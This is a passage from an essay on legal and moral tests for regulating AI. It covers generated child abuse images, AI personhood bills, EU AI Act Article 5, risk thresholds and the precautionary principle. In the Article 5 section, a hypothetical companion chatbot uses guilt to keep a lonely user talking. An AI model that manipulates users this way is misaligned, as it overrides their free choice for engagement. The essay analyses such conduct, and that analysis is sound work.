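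The argument from harm is stronger now than it was in 2002. Investigators may spend days searching for the child in a realistic generated image, which leaves them less time to find real children. Image generators may also have been trained on images of real abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

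These arguments do not cover every case. A man might use a model with clean training data, show the pictures to nobody and never touch a child. Many people would still want his conduct to be a crime because they think it is wrong to treat the rape of children as entertainment. That is a sincere moral position by Dworkin's standards, and a follower of Duff could call his conduct a public wrong because it degrades children as a group. Whether this justifies prison is a fair question, but the case for requiring developers to stop their models producing such images doesn't depend on the answer. The burden on investigators is reason enough, and developers lose almost nothing of value by complying.

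### Childlike sex robots

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), the Irish legal scholar John Danaher asked whether the law should forbid robots designed and used to act out these crimes, assuming that no person is harmed as a result. He argued that the criminal law may properly regulate conduct that is wrong even without harmful effects on others, and that using such a robot is wrong in this way because it damages the user's moral character or shows a disturbing insensitivity to what the act means. He concluded that there was a case for criminalising it, but presented the argument as tentative.

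One objection is that players of violent video games act out murder, and hardly anyone wants to jail them. Danaher's appeal to meaning partly answers this. Most players see a shooting game as a contest, whereas it is hard to see simulated sex with a childlike body as anything other than what it depicts. But the distinction is unclear, and a legislator who relied on character alone could ban many novels.

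The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested in 2014 that childlike robots might treat paedophiles the way methadone treats heroin addicts. In *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (2019), Danaher doubted that anyone could test this properly, so he favoured great caution.

Politicians have preferred to justify these bans by citing harm. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to ban the import of childlike sex dolls, with findings that the dolls lead to rape, though the evidence for this was thin. The bill died in the Senate. Australia made possession a crime in 2019. Most supporters of these laws would probably still want them if a perfect study found no effect on abuse, which suggests that Danaher's premises describe their reasons better than the official findings do. His argument is also stronger against sellers than users, because selling such a product is a public act, while catching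 a solitary user means searching homes.

### Bills against AI personhood and marriage

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, and both people and companies have it. No American state grants it to AI, and several have barred their judges from doing so. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, mainly with rivers and animals in mind. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed, and legislators have introduced 23 bills on the subject since 2022, according to Parham (2026), *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

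Some of the bills are much broader. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being recognized as spouses or domestic partners. A similar Missouri bill passed the state Senate in 2026, but a House committee unanimously rejected it. Ohio's HB 469 was still pending in August, and *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) suggests it will not pass this session.

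The sponsors give several reasons, each supporting a different part of these bills. One concerns harm. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. This is sensible, since a company that could shift blame onto software with no money would leave its victims without compensation. But requiring the developer or user to pay would achieve this directly. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that personhood might one day help victims, if an AI agent owned assets that a court could seize.

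Another reason is religious. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, has appealed to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image. A legislator may believe this, but it gives citizens of other faiths no reason to accept the law. Devlin himself thought the state should not enforce doctrines that citizens are entitled to disbelieve.

The declaration that AI is not sentient rests on a claim of fact, not on harm, offence or moral judgment, and a vote cannot make that claim true. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the odds of AI having inner experiences of any kind in the next ten years at between 25% and 30%. None of the bills it examined had an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. The article proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would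 have to vote again. The limit would not hurt the sponsors' position if they are right, and would make it easier to protect models from cruelty if they are wrong.

Of the bills' subjects, marriage fits Devlin's argument best. Joe Nicola, the Senate sponsor in Missouri, asks what would stop people from marrying an animal or a tree if they could marry an AI, and Parham notes that some of these arguments resemble those against gay marriage. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion but does not refute the bills. Gay couples were two people who could consent and who suffered from their exclusion, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can consent or suffer in this way.

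A marriage ban of this kind is also mild. It withholds only a legal status, sends nobody to prison, and leaves a user free to hold a ceremony. There are also good non-moral grounds for it. Spouses inherit from each other and may make medical decisions for each other. Because a company controls what a companion chatbot says, letting a chatbot marry could put a patient's treatment in the hands of a firm with a financial interest. Shawn Bayern, a law professor whom Parham interviewed, recommends asking of each right separately whom it would help and whom it might hurt. By that test, the ban on marriage looks defensible, if not yet needed, and the blanket ban on personhood looks premature.

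*Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 92% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May 2026 were unlikely to consider an AI partner. This is not an argument for a ban, since people can be unwilling to do something, such as join a monastery, without thinking it immoral.

### The 14-day limit

British law on embryo research shows how a legislature can draw a moral line without a shared morality to enforce. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members disagreed about how much protection an early embryo should have. Three of the sixteen opposed all research on embryos, and others objected to creating embryos for research. The majority recommended in 1984 that the law allow licensed research but prohibit keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more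 than 14 days after fertilisation.

The committee chose 14 days because a band of cells called the primitive streak appears at about day 15. After that the embryo can no longer split into identical twins, so one could say that an individual has begun to develop. This reason was not conclusive, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form. But the committee thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety", and a 14-day limit is easy to follow. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, and the House of Commons backed research by nearly two to one.

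This law worked as a compromise that gave opponents of embryo research a firm boundary and a regulator, and gave scientists legal certainty. Preventing harm does not explain it well, since an embryo without a nervous system cannot suffer, and a person who thinks destroying it is killing would not be satisfied with a 14-day limit. Devlin's theory does not explain it either, because the country had no shared conviction about embryo research.

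The 14-day limit on embryo research also lasted partly because it barely restricted scientists for 25 years, when they could not keep embryos alive that long. Two laboratories came close in 2016, and in 2024 the British regulator recommended moving the limit to 28 days. A compromise is easier to keep when it restricts people less. Norm 10, on the pace of automated AI research, would start to cost developers money almost immediately, and it would need a marker as easy to check as a date.

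### What the polls can justify

Americans are worried about the pace of AI, and the finding is consistent between pollsters:

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered the answers "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" and "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Of the respondents, 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The size of the party gap is less certain. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast" in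 September, while YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66% a few months earlier.

A legislator who cited these numbers to support a ban on fast AI development would not meet Devlin's standard. If 64% of adults hold a view, all twelve members of a randomly drawn jury would start out holding it only about one time in 200. Devlin's jury would talk before deciding, so this isn't a strict test, but he clearly wanted more than a comfortable majority.

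Answers to the question also need not be moral judgments. Someone who says "too fast" may believe the developers are acting wrongly, but may just as easily fear for their job or be annoyed by a new phone. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks and a retirement-age Republican who fears AI will make people lazy. Dworkin would want to know which of these reasons a majority shares. Most of them concern harm, so the legislator would do better to argue from harm or risk than to cite the percentages.

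People who want slower progress don't necessarily support a particular law, either. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

Still, a majority has more authority over companies than over private lives. Hart and Devlin were arguing about whether to imprison men for private sexual acts. Legislatures set speed limits and shop opening hours by ordinary majority, without showing that driving fast or trading late is immoral, and a testing requirement for a large company is more like those rules. Public support entitles a legislature to pass such a requirement, but it cannot show that the requirement is wise.

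If Americans share any moral conviction about AI, it may be that people should make the final decisions about other people's lives. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, release on parole or earlier medical treatment. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, and support crossed party lines, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). The duty to provide a human would fall mainly on hospitals, courts and public agencies, and none of the twelve norms for developers includes it.

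## The rights test: some acts are forbidden whatever their benefits

Under the rights test, the law should forbid conduct that violates a person's rights, even if the conduct does more good than harm overall. A standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, because the visitor has a right not to be killed.

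### Rights as trumps

Ronald Dworkin, who had criticised Devlin for trusting popular disgust, gave this idea its best-known form. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he called rights "political trumps held by individuals", meaning that a net gain to the community is not a sufficient reason to override them. A right that gave way whenever overriding it produced a net gain would add nothing to a cost-benefit analysis.

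Dworkin did not think rights were absolute. He allowed a government to override one to protect someone else's competing right, to prevent a catastrophe, or perhaps to obtain a very large public benefit. On his view, building a slightly better diagnostic model would not justify a developer secretly copying millions of medical records, though he might have decided differently if the model would end a pandemic.

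Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, turns the idea into a procedure for judging uses of AI. An assessor first excludes any use that violates a minimum set of rights, then compares the rest on performance. A hiring tool that secretly infers applicants' religion would fail at the first stage, however good the staff it picked. Ahn has not tried the procedure on real systems, and it depends on agreement about which rights belong in the minimum set.

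### Wrongs that leave no damage

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, and napping in your bed. He brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet. You lose nothing and never find out, but he has still wronged you.

Ripstein explains the wrong by what he calls sovereignty, each person's entitlement to decide how to use their own body and property, provided that everyone else can do the same. Others can violate this entitlement by damaging a person's body or property, or by using it for their own purposes without permission, as the napper does. Ripstein concludes that the law may forbid such use and that the harm principle cannot explain why.

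Defenders of the harm principle can reply that you would be upset if you found out. But you would be upset because he had no business being there, so the wrong has to come first. In 2000 the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute discussed the rape of an unconscious victim who never learns of it. They argued that the harm principle permits banning a harmless wrong if people would suffer harm without the ban. That gets the right result, but it seems an odd explanation of what the rapist did to *her*. A follower of Feinberg could say instead that you have an interest in controlling who enters your home. This works too, although it comes close to restating Ripstein's right as an interest.

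The disagreement matters for AI because software can use a person without affecting her life. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs from Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube to train facial-recognition software. Grumulaitis (2025), in *Legal Regulation of AI and Morality*, reports accusations against it in five European countries and a British fine of about $9.4 million, which the company has fought in court. Most people in such a database will never be the subject of a search. It is hard to identify what they lost under the harm test, but on Ripstein's account the company wronged them by using their faces for its own purposes.

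Fake nudes are a clearer case. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication, so it would not apply to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it. His act still fails the rights test. As with childlike sex robots, though, the law can more easily act against the seller of the tool than against a solitary user.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to turn such prohibitions into law. It bans certain practices outright because they "violate certain fundamental rights", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the article. The original article listed eight practices, given in full in *Prohibited AI practices*, and the amendments added two. Article 5 does not link each ban to a specific right, so the middle column below gives the right that seems most directly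 at stake.

| Banned practice | Right at stake | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Freedom to make one's own decisions | Only if they distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship | The same freedom, for people less able to defend it | Only with actual or likely significant harm |
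| Social scoring, which rates people by behaviour or personality | Dignity and equal treatment | Only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Presumption of innocence | Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts |
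| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Privacy and control of personal data | None, though targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Privacy and dignity | Medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from a person's biometric data | Privacy and non-discrimination | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and some police work |
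| Live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by police in public places | Privacy and free assembly | Three purposes, normally with prior authorisation |
| Realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent (added 2026) | Dignity, privacy and bodily integrity | Providers with adequate safeguards |
| Child sexual abuse material (added 2026) | Rights of the child | The same safeguards rule, and lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing |

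Only part of this list applies the rights test in its pure form. The scraping ban does, because a company breaks it by building the database, even if nobody uses it, and cannot defend itself by showing that the database helped catch criminals. The bans on manipulation, by contrast, require significant harm. So a companion chatbot that uses guilt to keep a lonely user talking for ten more minutes probably stays within the law, even though it interferes with his choice.

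The ban on live facial recognition has the most exceptions. Police may use the technology to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. No decision that harms a person's legal position may rest on the system's output alone.

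Before using the system, the police must consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without it. That is a cost-benefit judgment, which treating rights as trumps was supposed to exclude. Dworkin could accept the exception for abducted children, since a child's right to life competes with a passer-by's privacy. The exception for suspects is harder to justify this way, because no particular person's right need be in danger. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes absolute from relative prohibitions in Article 5 and describes the article's restrictive scope as limited.

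The list's legal basis also differs from its moral rationale. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the three bans aimed at law enforcement rest on the EU's data-protection powers, and the others rest on its power to harmonise the internal market.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of the eight original bans clearly covered the sexualised images that people made with Grok in early 2026. In July the EU adopted amendments that added the bans in the last two rows of the table. Michael McNamara, one of the parliamentarians responsible, said the purpose of "nudification" apps was "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" the people shown, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. He objects to how the apps treat people, regardless of any damage that follows.

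A provider breaks the new rule if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images without significant technical changes. These safeguards might include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

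AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that providers who take proper precautions should not be held responsible for users who bypass them, especially where the software is open-source. The final text mostly adopts this position, calling for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. This concession is sensible because a company cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded.

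Unlike Minnesota's ban, the new rule does not apply if the person shown gave explicit consent. It also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that expose nothing new. The AI Act exempts purely personal use, so it covers the company that supplied the tool but not the man with the secret image of his colleague.

The ban on child sexual abuse material covers wholly synthetic images. If the child does not exist, making the image violates no child's rights, so the rights test justifies the ban no better than the harm test does. The drafters argued instead from risk, citing the danger of "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children".

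The same package weakened other protections by delaying the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a college place. It postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Far more people apply for jobs and loans than appear in fake nudes, so the delay may matter more for rights than the new bans do.

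### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the European Commission explained in a review of the list that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. The ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Authorities have had only four months to enforce the original bans and three days to enforce the nudification ban, so the lack of fines is little evidence of whether companies comply.

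The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes how the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data-protection supervisor divide enforcement. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include most frontier developers' chatbots. National authorities handle most others, but some countries were slow to appoint theirs. In March 2026 the Commission's list had a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

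The AI Office has begun to use its powers elsewhere. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, who have separate duties under the Act, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October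 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified.

Even in force, the convention would have little direct effect on frontier developers. It obliges governments, and each government chooses how to address risks from private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, which already binds companies.

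### Victims nobody can name

Article 5 mostly protects people an inspector could identify, such as the woman in the picture or the job applicant under the emotion scanner. With the gravest dangers from frontier developers, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, nobody could say beforehand who would die, and if the pandemic never happened there would be no victims. A company that releases an untested model therefore does not obviously violate any particular person's rights.

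One answer is that exposing people to a risk without their consent can itself violate their rights. If someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head and the chamber is empty, the stranger is unhurt, but the player had no right to gamble with his life. The gamble wronged him before anyone knew how it would turn out. A developer that releases a dangerous model gambles with everyone's lives, though the chance of killing them is much lower.

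The philosopher David McCarthy defended a right against the imposition of risk in 1997. John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) ties the wrong of imposing risk to autonomy, because risk takes away safe options, much as a hidden landmine makes a field unsafe to cross even if nobody steps on it.

The obvious objection is that every motorist imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. If that violates their rights, the law must forbid driving, and probably gas cookers in blocks of flats too. Robert Nozick, who thought rights were strict limits on what anyone may do, raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and found that the natural-rights tradition gave little guidance on it. The law could treat only risks above some probability as violations of rights, but any particular number looks arbitrary, and choosing it would probably involve weighing the benefits.

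George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, gave a better reply in 1972. He argued that drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, so none can complain of ordinary driving, whereas a crop-duster imposes a risk on his neighbours that they do not impose on him. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave another in 2003, with a broader condition. He proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and food deliveries, and traffic rules, licences and compulsory insurance keep the system tolerably fair.

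Frontier AI meets this condition only partly. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot shares the risk of an engineered pandemic with the developer's shareholders but imposes no similar risk on them. He may benefit from new medicines, but nobody has promised him any. He also has no say in how much testing is enough, which the company largely decides. So the argument supports Norm 2, on testing before use or release, and gives some support to Norm 12, on sharing the gains. It does not support a ban on building frontier models, just as it does not support a ban on cars.

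The rights test is also awkward to apply when a small risk falls on many people. Suppose an AI release gives every person on Earth an extra one-in-100-million chance of dying. That is roughly the risk of driving one mile in the United States, so no individual has much of a complaint. Across eight billion people, however, it comes to 80 expected deaths. A court that considered each person's claim separately would dismiss them all, while a regulator who added them up would not.

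### When rights conflict

The 2026 amendments include a small, well-drafted provision on a conflict between rights. To find out whether a hiring tool discriminates against an ethnic minority, its provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law usually forbids it to process. The new Article 4a lets providers use such data only where strictly necessary and where no other data would be enough. They must not pass it to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article gives neither privacy nor non-discrimination absolute priority, and limits each to protect the other.

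Developers also claim rights. The EU's amending regulation acknowledges that the nudification ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but describes the interference as proportionate. In the United States, the First Amendment makes such a ban harder to defend, and courts are still deciding what it protects.

One question is whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The companies later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered separately whether that would still be true if the owners left those choices to an AI.

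People who *use* AI to express themselves have a stronger claim. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. But the judge hearing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law declined to suspend it. The two cases fit the rights test fairly well, because a woman has a right not to have strangers make fake nude pictures of her, while a politician has no right against mockery.

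The First Amendment also limits laws that make companies publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social-media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. Courts are more lenient about purely factual disclosures in commerce. A safety framework (Norm 3) contains facts about a company's tests, which the state could more easily require it to publish, but also opinions about which dangers matter. A law that required mainly the facts would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

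Releasing model weights might count as speech too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies poorly to weights, since nobody can read them as an argument. The court also accepted that the government may regulate what code *does* under a less demanding standard.

Developers' property claims mostly concern trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. But a company that hands over data knowing that the law allows disclosure cannot claim compensation. xAI made both property and speech arguments against a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. A requirement to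 publish model weights would be much easier to challenge in court, and it would defeat Norm 6, under which developers should protect their weights from theft.

Dworkin would have had little sympathy with most of these claims. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations could spend freely on elections, he objected that corporations are legal fictions with no opinions of their own. If he was right, a developer's rights mostly derive from the rights of its staff, shareholders and users. Users' interest in hearing what a model can tell them is a strong reason to oppose a law that censors political answers, but hardly a reason to oppose one that requires testing models for bioweapons risks.

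## The risk test: act before harm occurs

Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but the law still punishes drunk driving because it puts strangers at risk. Under the risk test, the law should treat other conduct the same way, acting on the probability and severity of harm before any harm occurs. This is the most direct argument for turning norms such as testing models and securing their weights into law.

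### Why the law punishes danger

Lawyers call such crimes endangerment offences. For some, prosecutors must prove that the defendant put people at risk. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, covers reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". For others, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant did something that is usually dangerous. In nearly every American state, for example, a driver with 0.08% blood alcohol is guilty of drunk driving even if the road was empty.

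One reason to punish risky acts before they cause harm is that whether they do can depend on luck. Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk and one of them kills a cyclist. Both made the same choice, so it is hard to believe that the other did nothing wrong just because no cyclist came past. Another reason is that punishing only drivers who crash would be a poor deterrent. The economists Steven Levitt and Jack Porter estimated in 2001 that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely as sober ones to cause a fatal crash. But the chance on any single trip is still small, and a drunk person will easily persuade himself that it won't happen to him.

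A fixed limit also catches some people who would have driven safely. Antony Duff argued that an experienced drinker still does wrong by driving over the limit, because he judges his own safety while everyone else has to rely on a common rule. That seems right when obeying the limit costs him only a taxi fare, but it would be less convincing if obeying meant losing his livelihood.

A developer that releases a model without testing what information it can give about pathogens resembles the drunk driver on the empty road. If nobody misuses the model, the developer was lucky. The comparison is imperfect because the case against drunk driving rests on thousands of deaths a year, and no such statistics exist for epidemics started with a chatbot's help. Douglas Husak, an American philosopher who thinks there are too many criminal laws, argued in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that the state should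 punish risky conduct only if the risk is substantial, the ban reduces it, the state could forbid people from directly causing the harm, and the defendant is culpable. Whether a given AI rule meets these conditions depends largely on the facts.

### The calculation

In 1947 an American court considered whether a barge owner was negligent after the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (P) times the gravity of the resulting injury (L). Hand was deciding who should pay after an accident, but a regulator can make the same comparison before one happens.

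Suppose a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is ten expected deaths. Another month of testing and better filters would halve the chance, saving five lives on average. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, a figure they derive largely from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The precaution is therefore worth about $65 million. If the testing costs $10 million and the delay costs users and the company another $40 million, the law should require the precaution.

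The cost of a precaution should be compared with the *reduction* in risk it brings, not the whole risk. A precaution that left the chance of an attack unchanged would be worth nothing, however terrible the attack. The result also depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the month of testing is worth only $6.5 million, less than it costs, and fails the test. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the month is worth $650 million, 13 times its cost.

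A company acting in its own interest would test too little, because it bears most of the $50 million while nearly all the people who might die are strangers to it. It may also lose customers to a rival that skips the test, which is a loss to the company but not to society, since the customers are still served.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of some dangerous industries have written down how much risk they will accept.

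| Activity | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plant | Damage to the reactor core | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| American nuclear plant | Large early release of radioactivity | About 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| American nuclear plant | Prompt death of an average nearby resident in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year |
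| Large airliner | Any one technical failure that would cause a catastrophe | About 1 in a billion per hour of flight |

The nuclear figures are goals that guide the regulator's decisions, and a plant does not break the law merely by missing one. The aircraft figure is how American and European regulators interpret a binding rule that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". Engineers derived it from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults, so they limited each to one per billion flight hours.

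The two industries' targets are hard to compare directly because they use different units. About 440 power reactors operate worldwide, so if each just met the core-damage target, there would be one damaged core roughly every 23 years. Airliners fly very roughly 80 million hours a year, so just meeting their target would mean about eight crashes a year from technical failures. Airliners do much better than that, but reactors have done worse than their target. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three units at Fukushima make five melted cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. Some of those reactors were of old or bad design, but the record is still a reason to distrust calculated probabilities.

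Risk calculations have also failed in aviation. Boeing classified a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as "major", a category in which regulators tolerate far more frequent failures than in the "catastrophic" category. Crashes involving the software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Nobody can yet set an equivalent number for AI and check that a model meets it. An engineer can run a thousand valves until they break, but a model's failures depend on what millions of users try and on how the model behaves in situations its testers did not think of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use limits on risk to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, but not yet rely on risk estimates to make the decisions themselves. Most developers' frameworks are based on capabilities. If a model can walk a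 novice through making a pathogen, for example, the company must add protections, however likely or unlikely a novice is to try.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies set such levels for every company, modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels. A laboratory that handles Ebola must have airlocks and full-body suits because of what Ebola does to people, and no one first estimates the chance of an escape. This approach looks like the best available substitute for probabilities, but it leaves out the benefits of the dangerous thing, which the calculation is at least meant to count.

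### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a guide for governments when the probabilities of harm are unknown. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. Almost anyone could accept this, since it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Activists and scientists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity. Under their version, an AI developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it.

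The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation. Banning a drug might prevent side effects but also kill patients the drug would have saved, so the principle forbids both the drug and the ban. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed nuclear plants as a precaution and burned more coal and gas instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

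Delaying AI causes the same kind of harm. A model that could help a terrorist design a pathogen might also help a laboratory design the vaccine, and one that finds security flaws for thieves can also find them for people who fix software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, listed precaution-based frameworks among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, citing a Hawaii bill as its example. The list also includes New York's frontier-model law.

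Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, offered a narrower version in 2006. He thought it reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about gains beyond what that option secures, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The worst case also has to be realistic, because otherwise any imagined disaster could justify a ban.

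The condition about gains is the difficult one for AI. Most people lose little by getting a better model a month later, so Gardiner's principle supports testing before release. It gives less support to an indefinite ban, because a person whose cancer a future model might cure cares a lot about the gains. Even with a one-year delay, a patient who dies during that year loses any chance of that cure. Precaution is therefore a better argument for short delays that produce information than for long ones that don't.

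### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has duties that follow the risk test, in addition to the bans in Article 5. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could do serious damage across the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

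A provider of such a model has four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

In 2025, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice that turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. A signatory must make an initial report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

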